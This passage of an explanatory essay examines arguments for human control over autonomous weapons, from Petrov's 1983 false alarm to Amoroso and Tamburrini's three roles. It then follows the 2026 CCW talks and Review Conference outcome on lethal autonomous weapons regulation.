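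The ICRC wants strict limits but accepts part of this objection. Its delegate told the Geneva meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

Better machines could therefore change what the law requires in practice. In 2003, an international tribunal judging the siege of Sarajevo asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Such a person can rely on good instruments. A commander with thoroughly tested software might lawfully use it over a wider area or for longer than one with poor software. But the commander would still have to decide whether the expected harm was acceptable, and could not fulfil that duty by citing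 the software's score.

### A guard against unforeseen failures

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alert as a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

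Petrov's decision is a good argument for keeping a person between a machine and a catastrophe, but the argument depends on his skill. He used knowledge of nuclear strategy that the software lacked, and he doubted a system that his superiors trusted. Another officer might have passed the warning on. If later software could compare a warning with radar data and the likely size of an attack, it might catch the same error.

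The argument is better when it concerns the size of a failure. Imagine a fleet that meets 1,000 friendly aircraft a year. Human crews fire at three of them and the software fires at one. But each year there is also a 1% chance of a hidden fault that makes every ship's software misfire at once, hitting 300 aircraft. The expected number of friendly aircraft hit each year is then:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 300 ≈ 4

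The software is now worse than the crews, although it would look three times better in ordinary tests. If someone can stop the firing after 20 aircraft, the total falls to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 1.2, which is the best result. These figures are invented, and nobody can know in advance the probability of a fault that nobody has thought of. But copies of one program can all make the same mistake on the same day, which people seldom do.

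Even here, the person helps only by noticing the fault and stopping the weapon in time. Someone who has monitored a reliable system for months may do neither, and a second program, written by a different team, might do both better. So this argument supports giving a person the power to interrupt only while people are good at using it, and is little help in deciding who should handle the ordinary cases.

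### Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), turn similar arguments into three roles for the person in charge:

- As a fail-safe actor, the person stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm.
- As an accountability attractor, the person meets the conditions under which a court could hold someone responsible for a crime.
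- As a moral agency enactor, the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The roles have different requirements. A fail-safe actor has to stay alert and have a working way to call off the attack. An accountability attractor has to know enough about the weapon to foresee what it may do, and without real control is just a moral crumple zone. A moral agency enactor has to make the decision, and being able to stop someone else's is arguably not enough. A tired sailor with a veto button could be a poor choice for all three roles.

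Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject a single level of human control for every weapon. A ship could be sunk if its crew had to deliberate over each incoming missile, but a rule that lets the ship's defenses fire without that deliberation would be far too permissive for a weapon that hunts fighters in a city. They want rules that set the level, on a version of Sharkey's five-level scale, according to the weapon's mission, where it operates, and how it perceives and acts.

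Such flexibility invites abuse, since any army can call its own weapon a special case. The proposed safeguard is a strict default under which people choose the targets, with looser control only where states have agreed internationally on an exception. Under such an exception, a human veto might be enough for a defensive weapon that fires only at incoming objects. This seems to me the right way to order the problem, though it leaves the hardest part, getting states to agree on the exceptions, to diplomacy.

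### Judgement, control and results in official texts

Four official texts show which of these reasons governments have been willing to write down.

| Text | What it demands | Would better machines change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomy in weapons (2023 version) | Human judgement, plus tested results | Not the wording, but "appropriate" judgement could come to mean less involvement |
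| US–Chinese nuclear statement (2024) | Human control | No |
| Elements agreed in the weapons convention talks (September 2026) | Control and human judgement, to ensure that attacks are lawful | They could change how much control is needed and when, but people would still have to judge |
| Review Conference mandate (November 2026) | Nothing yet of any weapon or its users | There is no rule to change |

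The US Defense Department revised its 2012 directive in January 2023 but kept the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement. American officials have explained that this means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without necessarily controlling it manually. They say the right amount of involvement varies with the weapon and the situation.

Much of the rest of the directive is about results. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships. Better machines would pass the tests more easily, and officials might then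 accept less human involvement as "appropriate".

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement includes no condition about performance, so even a perfect machine would not satisfy it. But the statement isn't a treaty, and it does not cover the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. The decision would still be under human control in the statement's sense if a president had only a few minutes to react to a false warning.

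### What states agreed in September 2026

In the weapons convention talks, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts spent three years on a set of elements for a possible agreement and adopted them by consensus in September 2026. Its earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the phrase had become "control and human judgement".

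The new word order matters because "human" now clearly describes only the judgement. Israel's delegate said that the old phrase seemed to require continuous human control, when people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, settings and the decision to activate it. Britain called human mechanisms one part of a larger set of controls. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that "indirect" control could become remote or merely procedural.

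Some delegations wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that an air-defence crew with seconds to respond could not intervene meaningfully, and that such a rule seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Canada thought people could exercise control before or during an attack, and should use their judgement to decide which was needed.

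The definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on who picks the target. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition covers any system *capable* of the relevant functions, whatever its designers intended. It includes a weapon that chooses which objects to attack within a category, such as tanks. The chair distinguished this from attacking a specific group that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. Neither test depends on how accurately the weapon recognises a tank.

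The agreed text gives legal compliance as the reason for control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states cut the reference to ethical considerations, along with references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on changes. The cuts removed the dignity argument's clearest basis in the text, as well as several requirements for how the machine performs. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, and it includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

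### The case against binding limits, and for them

States that resist a treaty do not generally argue that machines should have final authority. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control an important way to ensure that attacks are lawful, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. He said existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that he had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that these weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. The last point is a claim about skill and needs the same evidence as the opposite claim.

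The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint. Its delegate wanted experts to work out in more detail how that law applies, smaller groups to discuss technical questions, and countries to share their practices voluntarily. This approach has some merit because the technology is changing quickly, and a rule written for today's weapons could fit later ones badly. Before the November conference, the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, WGCU reports.

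Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It opposes basing a treaty on the text and does not want states to have to share source code or training data. India wanted more time for discussion. Its delegate said states face different security conditions, and warned against stigmatising new technology or obstructing legitimate research.

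Supporters of a treaty answer that national discretion makes the rules hard to rely on. Austria's delegate warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law, and said another round of discussion would not resolve the disagreements. Switzerland wanted a binding agreement but was open to combining it with political commitments. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, but within the convention, so that the major military powers would take part.

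If each army decides for itself what counts as appropriate judgement, its enemies and its own citizens can hardly tell whether it has followed the rule. But a treaty without the states that build most of these weapons would leave those weapons unregulated, at least at first. Supporters of such a treaty can point to the 1997 landmine treaty, which other countries negotiated outside the UN process. The United States never ratified it but, as WGCU notes, gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles.

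### The Review Conference of November 2026

According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. However, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one state can block a decision that nearly all the others support.

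The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

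Under the mandate, the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Until the group finishes, the mandate does not require a person to approve, supervise or be able to stop an attack, and armies remain bound by the existing law of war and their own national rules.
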